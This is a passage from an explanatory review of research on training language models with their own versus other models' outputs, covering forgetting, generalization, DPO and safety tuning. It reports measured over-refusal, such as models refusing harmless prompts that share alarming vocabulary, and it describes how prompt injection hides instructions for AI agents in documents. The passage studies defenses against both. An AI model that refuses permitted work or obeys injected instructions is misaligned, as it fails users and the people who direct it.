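Both methods in the top row preserved old abilities better than both in the bottom row, and pushing down wrong answers made little difference. The first column nearly isolates the effect of data source, because 1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new samples throughout training. SimPO is a preference-tuning loss similar to DPO, and here it used pairs written entirely by other models. The SimPO result is the most direct evidence that off-policy preference pairs cause more forgetting. But it comes from one task and one small model, and SimPO has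 no reference model to limit drift, so DPO might forget less.

### How fresh the samples need to be

Chen and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The three tasks were following precise instructions, answering MMLU exam questions and solving Countdown puzzles, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote the SFT responses. Each cell in this table gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points.

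| Trained task and model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| MMLU, Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Countdown, Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Some of this "forgetting" is probably not lost knowledge. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero. The model probably kept using the format of the puzzles, since it seems unlikely that 10,000 number puzzles erased everything it knew about conversation. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a little retraining can restore forgotten abilities.

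The KL penalty doesn't explain GRPO's advantage, because removing it changed little except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that doesn't compare responses within a group, also caused little forgetting in most cases, though the model usually learned less.

The researchers then had the starting model write the SFT data itself and kept only its correct answers, but this did not prevent forgetting. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own MMLU answers, compared with 28.9 after training on the 70B model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO. Having the current model write new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts) worked better. In tests of two Qwen models on two tasks, this roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. SFT on responses saved from a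 GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO. So a developer may not need new samples at every step to limit forgetting, which would greatly reduce the compute required.

The poor results from training on the starting model's own samples are hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor*, whose theory predicts that a model's own correct answers should move it least. Measured divergence doesn't resolve the conflict. Training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on its own MMLU answers produced a KL divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points elsewhere, while training it on the 70B model's answers produced a larger divergence of 9.2 but a smaller loss of 11.9 points. Across all of Chen and colleagues' runs, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. They estimated the divergence from 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise. Another possible explanation is that a handful of saved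 samples poorly represents everything the model might say, and repeated training on them makes the model overconfident in those answers.

### Studies that change only the source

RL and SFT runs differ in more than who wrote the responses. RL also uses a different loss, learns from wrong answers, and usually gets one score for a whole response. Distillation allows a cleaner comparison because everything except the writer of the responses can stay the same. A student model learns to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities at every position in a response. The teacher writes the response in off-policy distillation, while the student writes it in on-policy distillation and the teacher still supplies its probabilities at each position.

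In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) made this comparison with Llama and Qwen students of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. They also varied the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence in the loss. For the Llama models, the best average accuracy was 72% with on-policy responses and 73% with off-policy ones.

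On-policy responses didn't reduce forgetting either. At the lower learning rate, scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, whichever model wrote the responses. At five times that rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a finer comparison on Countdown, off-policy distillation caused slightly less forgetting at nearly every learning rate. The learning rate also largely determined how many of the model's weights changed.

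The source did matter when the loss used reverse KL, which worked much better with the student's own responses. Suppose the teacher considers two possible next tokens equally likely, while the student gives the first one a probability of only 0.1%. The forward KL gradient raises the first token's score in proportion to the gap between the two models' probabilities, which is about 0.5. The reverse KL gradient is scaled by the student's own probability for the token, so it is only about 0.007. Reverse KL therefore teaches the student little about good tokens it would almost never write, and teacher-written responses contain more of those tokens.

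Piskorz and colleagues also told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained on their own responses with reverse KL mostly continued to answer in English, but students trained with the other three combinations of data and loss switched almost entirely to Spanish. On-policy data can keep a student from picking up some of its teacher's incidental habits, but in this experiment it did so only with reverse KL.

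These results are hard to reconcile with the large differences in the RL studies. The learning rate can't fully explain the discrepancy, because Shenfeld and colleagues varied it too. The type of feedback may matter more. If a teacher gives three words equal probability, distillation trains the student to do the same, while SFT pushes the student toward whichever word is in the data. Each teacher also came from the same family as its student, and most responses were only about 100 tokens long, so the off-policy text may not have differed much from the student's own. In a single set of runs with longer math solutions, on-policy distillation with reverse KL got the best score, although the learning rate still determined how much forgetting occurred.

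Other recent studies conflict, and most of them vary more than the source of the training data. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model trained on its own responses with feedback from a "self-teacher" forgot less than one given SFT on that teacher's successful answers. *VLA-OPD* (2026) reports a similar pattern in robots. As SFT on recorded demonstrations improved performance on the target tasks, success on unseen object-handling tasks fell toward zero, while RL and on-policy distillation mostly avoided this collapse. However, *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) argues that training on outside data can work better than on-policy self-distillation if developers also merge models.

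A compromise that uses fewer resources is to have the model rewrite outside data in its own words before SFT. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), this reduces the forgetting of general abilities and safety training. More familiar wording also helped in InCo-DPO's rewriting experiment, which measured win rate rather than forgetting.

### Does RL generalize better?

Before the work on forgetting appeared, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that RLHF generalized better than SFT to inputs unlike the training data, but made a model's outputs less diverse. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports a similar effect in reasoning models, where both SFT and RL reduced the diversity of answers to math problems, RL much more than SFT.

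In 2025, Chu and colleagues summarized the claim as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". They trained models on a card game and a navigation task, then tested them on altered versions. As SFT continued, performance on the altered versions kept falling, according to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

Later papers question whether SFT was tested fairly. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' SFT examples contained no long chains of reasoning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT can match or beat RL on new inputs if its training data is suitable, for instance if the prompts vary.

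Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed rebuttal in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on math problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. RL raised its average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. They also ran SFT on the same problems, with one correct solution for each, written either by the stronger Qwen3-14B or by the RL-trained Qwen 2.5 7B. The two SFT runs used the same loss and nearly the same number of examples, so they differed almost only in which model wrote the solutions. Both did about as well as RL on math but worse on the other tasks, where the RL-trained model's solutions led to better results than Qwen3-14B's.

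Part of what looks like a failure to generalize in the averages may be a change in answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%, far below chance, probably because it answered in a form the grading program couldn't read. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the same model scored 42.1, compared with 33.8 for the model trained on solutions from the RL-trained version of Qwen3-14B.

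Hou and colleagues also noticed that RL had trained on eight attempts at each problem and SFT on only one. When they gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, it nearly matched RL on the other tasks. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts closed the remaining gap, perhaps because many wrong solutions contain sound steps. A mixture with 90% of the data from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better than RL. The researchers attribute the gains to the larger datasets' coverage of rare solution methods. This is good evidence that imitation can generalize, but RL was still needed to produce the model that wrote most of the data in the best mixture.

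On-policy data helped with harder problems in Piskorz and colleagues' study. They trained student models on Countdown puzzles with three numbers and tested them on puzzles with four. Students that had learned from more on-policy responses scored 10 to 15% higher, with either direction of KL divergence. But after all the students went through RL on four-number puzzles, some that had learned from the teacher's responses ended up ahead.

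### How well DPO judges unfamiliar responses

For DPO, generalization also depends on how a judgment about one response carries over to others. The log-ratio in the DPO loss, multiplied by β, is an implicit reward that can rank any two responses. Researchers compare its rankings with those of an explicit reward model, which computes a score from its internal representation of the whole response.

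Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that the explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate on data like their training pairs. On unfamiliar datasets, the explicit model did better in over 90% of comparisons, by three points on average and by up to seven. The implicit model also did worse than the explicit one when the prompts stayed the same but a different model wrote the responses.

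Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the weakness to sensitivity to wording. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer a few statements of agreement over statements of disagreement, then paraphrased the statements. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly. DPO acts directly on the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the probability of one response can lower that of another with the same meaning but different wording.

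Real preference data produced a less extreme result. Razin and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback and measured how often each kind of reward ranked a pair correctly:

| Test responses | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback test set | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

DPO's implicit reward did better than the explicit reward model on math and code, so it isn't worse on all unfamiliar inputs. It is weak specifically when familiar content is worded in unfamiliar ways. This favors on-policy pairs, because what a model learns from another writer's wording may not transfer to its own phrasing of the same answer. The choice of reward for labeling those pairs also matters. When Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma 2B, the model's length-controlled win rate reached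 13.9% with an explicit reward model labeling the new responses and 11.1% with DPO's implicit reward labeling them.

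## Safety training on a model's own responses or on other models' responses

The strongest claim for on-policy data is about safety. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues found that models trained on pairs of their own responses complied with harmful requests far less often than models trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses over their own. The choice of data made almost no difference on general benchmarks.

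### Seven ways to build the same 10,000 pairs

The study used six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The researchers first ran SFT on each model with 50,000 UltraFeedback examples and 50,000 SafeRLHF examples. They then took 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, built preference pairs for them in seven ways, and ran DPO with the same settings each time. The table shows attack success rates on 100 AdvBench prompts, which ask for harmful help directly. An attack counts as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer its worst rating.

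| Chosen response | Rejected response | Who compared them | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | Model's own | Reward model | 16% | 14% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | Reward model | 30% | 22% |
| SafeRLHF's preferred response | SafeRLHF's other response | Human annotators | 27% | 26% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from six small models | Reward model | 26% | 28% |
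| GPT-4o's | Model's own | Nobody | 56% | 54% |
| A larger model's | Model's own | Nobody | 50% | 55% |
| SafeRLHF's preferred response | Model's own | Nobody | 64% | 57% |

Pairs of the model's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models, and the three recipes at the bottom of the table gave the three highest rates. The pattern was similar on prompts from HH-RLHF. The results don't include the SFT models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the worst recipes made the models more dangerous or just failed to make them safer.

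For the general benchmarks, Wang and colleagues trained a separate set of models on UltraFeedback prompts. Each model's average on five tests varied by at most two points between recipes, and they concluded that the problem is specific to safety. That conclusion goes a little far, because the five tests are multiple-choice and preference tuning often hardly changes such scores, whereas in other studies the source of the pairs clearly affected chat quality. Scores on individual tests also varied more than the averages. One Mistral model scored 37% on MMLU after training on pairs that preferred GPT-4o's responses to its own, compared with 47% after training on the original UltraFeedback pairs, but its TruthfulQA score was 50% instead of 39%.

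Still, the safety result is surprising, because Pan and colleagues found that improvement on general tasks came mainly from raising the quality of the chosen responses, and GPT-4o presumably wrote better responses to these prompts than a 7-billion-parameter model did.

### Learning to recognize the writer

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a shortcut. A model could reduce its loss by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning which answers are dangerous. Curci and colleagues argued something similar about students trained on a single pair of writers.

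They have two pieces of evidence for this. With GPT-4o's responses, the DPO loss fell to almost zero within the first few training steps, while with the model's own pairs it fell slowly and stayed fairly high. They also used a classifier to measure linear separability. It gave nearly all of GPT-4o's responses a score close to 1 and nearly all of the model's own a score close to 0. For pairs of the model's own responses, the scores overlapped.

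A slight change in style can make the loss that small. Suppose both responses are 200 tokens long, and training makes each token of the chosen response 13% more likely and each token of the rejected one 12% less likely. The log-ratios are then about +25 and −25. With β at 0.1, as in this study, the margin is 5 and the loss is about 0.007. The pair's weight in the update also falls from 0.5 to about 0.007, so the model learns very little more from it, even if it hasn't yet learned anything about safety.

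Across the models and recipes, attack success was lowest at moderate separability. The researchers suggest that very similar responses may not differ enough in safety to teach the model anything, while very different ones let it learn shortcuts. But the recipes with different separability also used different writers and judges, so we can't conclude that separability was the cause.

They then tried to find the shortcut. Starting from pairs that preferred SafeRLHF's responses over the model's own, they removed one difference at a time:

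| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Equal average length | 49% |
| Stray formatting removed, such as "User:" labels | 60% |
| Both responses equally relevant to the prompt | 53% |

With 100 prompts, the margin of error on the difference between two of these rates is about 14 points, so none of the changes had a detectable effect. Length, stray formatting and relevance are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The shortcut theory could still be right, because vocabulary or tone could also reveal which model wrote a response. Wang and colleagues didn't combine the three controls, and they don't report how separable the responses were afterwards.

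Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer another theory of why DPO overfits on safety data. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, they argue that models understand one response in a pair better than the other. Their method compensates by adjusting how strongly training pushes the model toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one.

### Off-policy pairs and mixed-source pairs

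Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs, but the original SafeRLHF pairs don't fit neatly with that. Alpaca models wrote both responses in those pairs, which makes them off-policy for all six models. They still led to an average attack success rate of 26%, less than half the rate for any of the mixed-source recipes. (The paper abbreviates SafeRLHF's preferred responses as "HC", for human-chosen. Its conclusion treats them as responses from humans, but people only selected them.)

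Two of the recipes use the same chosen responses and differ only in the rejected ones. The average rate was 26% when the rejected response came from SafeRLHF and 57% when it was the model's own, with an increase for every model. Using the model's own responses made the data more on-policy, so unfamiliar text can't be the main reason for the failure. The mismatch between the chosen and rejected responses is a more likely reason. The models had also seen SafeRLHF examples during SFT, which made Alpaca's writing more familiar to them than another model's would normally be, and this may have helped.

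A simpler possibility, however, is that the mixed-source recipes train the model away from its own way of refusing. Suppose a model already refuses half of the harmful prompts. When a reward model compares two of its responses, a refusal should usually score higher than a harmful answer. In the mixed-source recipes, DPO always treats the model's response as the rejected one, even if it is a perfectly good refusal. *More is Less* doesn't report how many of the rejected responses were safe, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

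A judge compared the two responses in all four recipes with average rates below 30%, and in none of the three with rates above 50%. The effects of selection and source are therefore confounded. The full table of results from Wang and colleagues has no row for the recipe that would help to separate them, in which a reward model chooses between GPT-4o's responses and the model's own.

The three recipes that used a reward model offer the closest available comparison. With the same kind of judge, the average rate was 14% for the model's own responses, 22% for the pool of 11 models and 28% for the pool of six. So perhaps 8 to 14 points of the difference are due to the source of the responses, while the recipes without a comparison did at least another 26 points worse. Even the smaller gap may partly reflect mismatched pairs, because the best and worst responses in a pool often come from different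 models.

For Llama 3.1, the difference between 16% with its own pairs and 27% with the SafeRLHF pairs could be due to chance. All six models did better with their own pairs, which makes chance a less likely explanation overall, although every comparison used the same 100 prompts.

Wang and colleagues also report a second measure, which counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock refusal phrase. On that measure, the average attack success rate was 36% with pairs from the pool of 11 models and 54% with the model's own pairs, and the pool's rate was no higher for any model. The two measures sometimes give very different results. One Mistral model trained on the original SafeRLHF pairs had an attack success rate of 4% when judged by GPT-4o and 90% when judged by refusal phrases.

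GPT-4o's ratings are probably more accurate, since keyword matching misses refusals with unusual wording. In the paper's sample answers, the model trained on the large pool began "Sorry, but I can't complete this task", while the one trained on its own responses called the request "not appropriate for this platform". A pool that includes GPT-4o may simply teach the model to refuse in more conventional wording.

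A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on both measures. *DOG-DPO* (2026), a paper on selecting preference pairs for safety, includes a test on harmless prompts for this reason. *More is Less* has no such test, so some of the apparent safety could be excessive caution.

### Later tests of the source

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication. They also ran DPO on 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, using either the dataset's own pairs or pairs drawn from 50 responses that the model being trained had written to each prompt. One model scored these responses for helpfulness and another for harm, and the scores determined the pair. The table shows the share of AdvBench prompts that drew a response rated at least 3 out of 5 for harm, a stricter standard than Wang and colleagues used.

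| Model | Dataset's pairs | Model's own pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 66.3% | 58.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The results mostly agree in direction with *More is Less*, but the gains are modest. Alpaca 7B had generated the dataset's pairs, so both sets of pairs were close to on-policy for it. Most of its improvement therefore probably came from choosing among 50 responses with a different judge.

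Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions. Mistral's harmful rate rose from almost zero to 75.4% if it had trained on the dataset's pairs and to 71.3% if it had trained on its own pairs. The choice of pairs affected the rate far less than the later fine-tuning did.

The content of the responses made more difference in an SFT experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained the Llama 3 8B base model on stock refusals, on the usual responses of its instruction-tuned version, or on that version's explanations of why a request was harmful. After further training on harmless instructions, the models gave harmful responses at rates of 79.8%, 68.7% and 60.6%, respectively. The same model wrote the usual responses and the explanations, so the gap between the last two rates can't be due to which model wrote them. They think stock refusals are easy to learn but also easy to overwrite,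 because they are unlike the model's normal text and have little to do with the specific request.

Testing whether off-policy pairs are a problem in themselves requires pairs in which one outside model wrote both responses. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used such pairs in *Meta-SecAlign* to study a related kind of safety, resistance to prompt injection. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads, hoping the agent will follow them. The chosen response in each pair carries out the user's request, and the rejected one carries out the hidden instruction. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on pairs written by the model itself, by the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003, or by GPT-5.

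| Test | Before training | Own pairs | Davinci pairs | GPT-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, attacks that succeed | 99.7% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 36.2% |
| InjecAgent, attacks that succeed | 53.8% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 28.5% |
| AgentDojo, attacks that succeed | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0% | 7.7% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks completed | 59.8% | 84.5% | 15.5% | 57.7% |

This design largely prevents the shortcut in *More is Less*. The researchers drew the user's requests and the hidden instructions from the same dataset, so an omelette recipe might be preferred over a history of yoga in one pair and rejected in favor of it in another. A classifier that saw only the responses would have almost no basis for telling which one was preferred. The weak results with GPT-5's pairs therefore suggest that unfamiliar writing can harm safety training even when the two responses match in style.

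The davinci pairs don't fit that explanation, though. They were also unfamiliar to the model, but after training on them it resisted attacks about as well as it did after training on its own pairs. It did badly on ordinary tasks instead, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of davinci's answers. The comparison covered only one model, so it would be unwise to read much into the exact figures.

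### Self-generated safety data without preference pairs

Much of the research from 2026 concerns reasoning models. Safety training often makes these models worse at reasoning, an effect researchers call the safety tax. Several teams have tried to reduce it by training on the model's own responses instead of a teacher's. Most of them don't use preference pairs, so their results are evidence about the source of the text but not about the mismatch within a pair.

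In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) told a model that the next prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. They kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted and trained the model on them with the instruction removed. They compared this with several published methods, including some that use a stronger model's responses, on seven Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Their safety score, where lower is better, averages the rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks with the rate of refusals of harmless prompts. ThinkSafe had the best score for six models. For the seventh, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, training on a set of 1,000 teacher-written examples called STAR-1 scored 13.6% to ThinkSafe's 19.1%, but left the model worse at reasoning.

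These datasets differ in much more than which model wrote the responses. In a more controlled comparison, Lee and colleagues used the same procedure to generate data from two small models of similar size, then trained each model on the other's data. The DeepSeek model's safety score rose by 14.3 points with Qwen's data, compared with 8.0 points with its own. But swapping the data made both models worse at reasoning, and Qwen's score fell by 22.6 points. In this experiment, the source of the data seems to have affected the loss of reasoning ability more than the gain in safety.

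Training on a model's own responses wasn't enough by itself. When Lee and colleagues left out the instruction to refuse, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's safety score (lower is safer) went from 19.6% to 21.3%, while with the instruction it fell to 4.5%. In the version without the instruction, they kept a prompt only if all five of the model's responses were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely 95% of the time passes that filter 77% of the time, but one that it answers safely half the time passes only 3% of the time. Most of the data therefore came from prompts that the model already tended to answer safely.

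ThinkSafe's responses are also fixed before training starts. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, took the next step with OPSA, a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model. Only the teacher sees an extra safety instruction. These are the averages for five Qwen3 and DeepSeek models:

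| Training data | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| A 70B teacher's responses (SafeChain) | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| The model's own saved responses (ThinkSafe) | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| The model's current responses (OPSA) | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

For harmful answers and reasoning, the order is what supporters of on-policy data would predict, although the teacher's responses caused the fewest unnecessary refusals. But each step also changes something besides the source of the responses. SafeChain's teacher had no instruction to refuse, and OPSA trains on token-by-token probabilities instead of imitating whole responses.

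OPSA also did better than ThinkSafe in 13 of 20 comparisons that used more elaborate attacks. Its advantage was clearest when an attacker supplied the opening words of the model's answer, probably because OPSA's training signal is strongest in the first few tokens. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe for three of the five models when an attacking model could revise its prompts after each failure.

Other results are less favorable to self-generated data. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) retested STAR-1 and ThinkSafe in *EOPSA*. For two of three models, training on STAR-1's teacher-written examples blocked more attacks than training on ThinkSafe's self-generated ones, 88.3% compared with 79.5% for one model and 92.0% compared with 70.4% for the other. The third was almost a tie. STAR-1 achieved this partly by making the models refuse more prompts overall, including 13% to 29% of harmless ones,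 compared with 3% to 4% for ThinkSafe.

Liu and colleagues also found that on-policy self-distillation transfers a lot of style that is irrelevant to safety. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between student and teacher, and over half of the divergence in that group came from tokens with no bearing on safety, such as punctuation and function words. The safety instruction had changed how the teacher wrote as well as which requests it answered. Training on only the safety-related tokens, about 2% of the total, made the models safer than training on all tokens.

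The teacher's habits can do more serious harm. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher written safety principles and used it to train a Qwen model that reads images. The model's score on one safety benchmark rose from 68.6% to 99.5%, but judges found its answers more helpful than the original model's only 25% of the time, because they had become short and formulaic.

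The researchers blame the combination of a teacher whose answers become terser when it is given the principles and a reverse KL loss, which penalizes the student for text the teacher is unlikely to produce. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which describes a similar method, recommends reverse KL because this penalty discourages unsafe answers. Both points seem right, and the outcome probably depends on how good the teacher's answers are.

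On-policy training doesn't rule out shortcuts either. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a DeepSeek model trained on its own responses with GRPO refused 98.7% of a set of harmful prompts, but also 94.7% of harmless prompts with the same alarming vocabulary, such as questions about defending against an attack. The paper's own training method aims to break the link between such words and refusal. A model trained with it refused 98.0% of the harmful prompts and 32.7% of the harmless ones. The two models would have looked about equally safe on a test with only harmful prompts, like the one in *More is Less*.

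## The case that alignment tuning mostly changes style and opening words

In several of the experiments so far, preference pairs taught models to use headings, write longer answers or give stock refusals, along with what the researchers intended. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that in general a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. Alignment tuning here means SFT and preference tuning together.

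If the hypothesis is right, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a 2023 base model, on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, without preference tuning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all sounded roughly like the same helpful assistant.

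Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and 65% of the time for DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same base model trained on 52,000 Alpaca examples.

This was surprising in 2023, but it is indirect evidence, because a small dataset can cause a large change in a model's behavior. The percentages also include ties, so GPT-4 won outright in 57% of comparisons.

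### Counting the words that change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the change directly. They measured token distribution shift, the change in a model's next-token probabilities between its base and tuned versions, as follows:

1. Give the tuned model a question and record its answer, always taking its most likely next token.
2. At each position, show the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point.
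3. Find where the tuned model's next token ranks in the base model's list of likely tokens.
4. Call the position unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

Suppose a user asks for the smallest dog breed, and the tuned model answers "Thank you for asking! The smallest dog breed is the Chihuahua." Counting each word and punctuation mark as a token, and using invented ranks, the result might be:

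| Tuned model's tokens | Rank in the base model's list | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Thank | 40 | Shifted |
| you, for | 1 | Unshifted |
| asking | 3 | Marginal |
| ! | 2 | Marginal |
| The, smallest, dog, breed, is, the, Chihuahua, final period | 1 | Unshifted |

Here 77% of positions are unshifted, 15% are marginal and 8% are shifted. Over 1,000 prompts, the actual averages for Llama 2 7B and its chat version were almost the same, at 77.7%, 14.5% and 7.8%. In a similar example from the paper, "Chihuahua" was at an unshifted position, and the base model could write the whole answer once it was given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

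Lin and colleagues put the share of shifted tokens at 5% to 7% across three pairs of models, slightly below what their averages imply for Llama 2. One pair compared Llama 2 with its chat version, which had gone through both SFT and preference tuning. The other two compared Llama 2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral Instruct, and those tuned models had only had SFT. So none of the three comparisons isolates the effect of preference tuning.

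The shifted tokens were mostly words that organize an answer or set its tone. "Here" and "1" start lists, "However" and "cannot" introduce warnings and refusals, and "Remember" leads into a closing reminder. Words that carry facts rarely shifted. The two models' predictions also became more similar as an answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice ranked, on average, among the base model's top five.

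### Copying the style with a prompt

A prompt might produce the same style without training. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens that contains general instructions for an assistant and three sample answers. The samples engage with the question, list points in detail and end with a summary. One responds to a vengeful request with sympathy, an ethical objection and better suggestions.

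GPT-4 rated answers to 800 ordinary instructions for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 other instructions. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Base model | Simple prompt | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

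The style of the examples clearly mattered, since examples with plain answers raised Llama 2 7B's score only to 3.18. With URIAL, the model's safety rating was 4.29, compared with 1.57 for a simple prompt and 5.00 for the chat version. Using eight examples instead of three raised the safety rating to 4.97.

But ratings for clarity and engagement reward style by design. A later study of the same base model found that URIAL does less well on tests with right answers.

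### Changing only the final layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate restyling from deeper changes. In a language model, a final matrix W turns the internal state, also called the hidden state h, into next-token scores:

scores = W · h

The researchers left everything that produces h as it was in the base model. They trained only W, making the model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of the tuned version. The new W can favor "To find the total" over a heading at the start of a math answer, for example, but it can't change how the other layers process the question. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

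| Version | GSM8K (math) | TruthfulQA | Harmful answers on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| Trained on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 42% | 84% |
| URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 7% |
| New final layer only | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |

On average across the 7B and 13B models, the new layer recovered 58% of the chat version's gain in math, about four-fifths of its gain in truthfulness, and all of its measured gain in safety. LIMA's examples made the 7B model less safe, probably because they taught it to answer questions but only 13 of them showed how to handle harmful ones.

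One math problem in the paper illustrates what the new layer missed. The model with the new layer set out the steps correctly, then added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894. The chat version got the correct total, $694. The two totals differed by a single shifted token, the first digit, where the base model's top choice was 8 and the chat version's was 6.

The base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens, and the new layer removed nearly all of those differences. The smaller differences later in the answer were harder to remove. This suggests that the early differences are mostly changes in style, while some of the later ones depend on processing that a new final layer can't do.

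The perfect safety score is limited evidence because AdvBench's requests are openly harmful, and the test can't measure any remaining difference between the models once both score 0%.

### A few words from a smaller model

In *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), a large base model writes most of each answer, and a small tuned model occasionally supplies a word. The method relies on base models' tendency to be unsure where tuning changes the choice of token. In one comparison, the base model's top token had a probability below 50% at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions that tuning had affected.

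The small model supplies tokens only when the large model's top probability for the next token falls below a cutoff, which was 30% or 40% in the main tests. It contributes about a tenth of the text. The table shows average scores on eleven benchmarks.

| Large and small models | Large base model | Small tuned model | Large base model, nudged | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
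| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In one test, models had to join the last letters of several words. The large Gemma base model solved 6.7% of these problems and the small tuned model solved 4.7%, but together they solved 86.0%. The small model is very unlikely to have supplied the skill, since it didn't show it by itself.

Still, the base models scored low partly because their answers were in an unusable form. Gemma's 27B base model scored 7.6% on questions about whether a coin ends up heads or tails, where guessing would get about half right. Much of the gain from nudging probably came from getting the model to answer the question at all, which is roughly what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts.

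### Fewer plausible continuations

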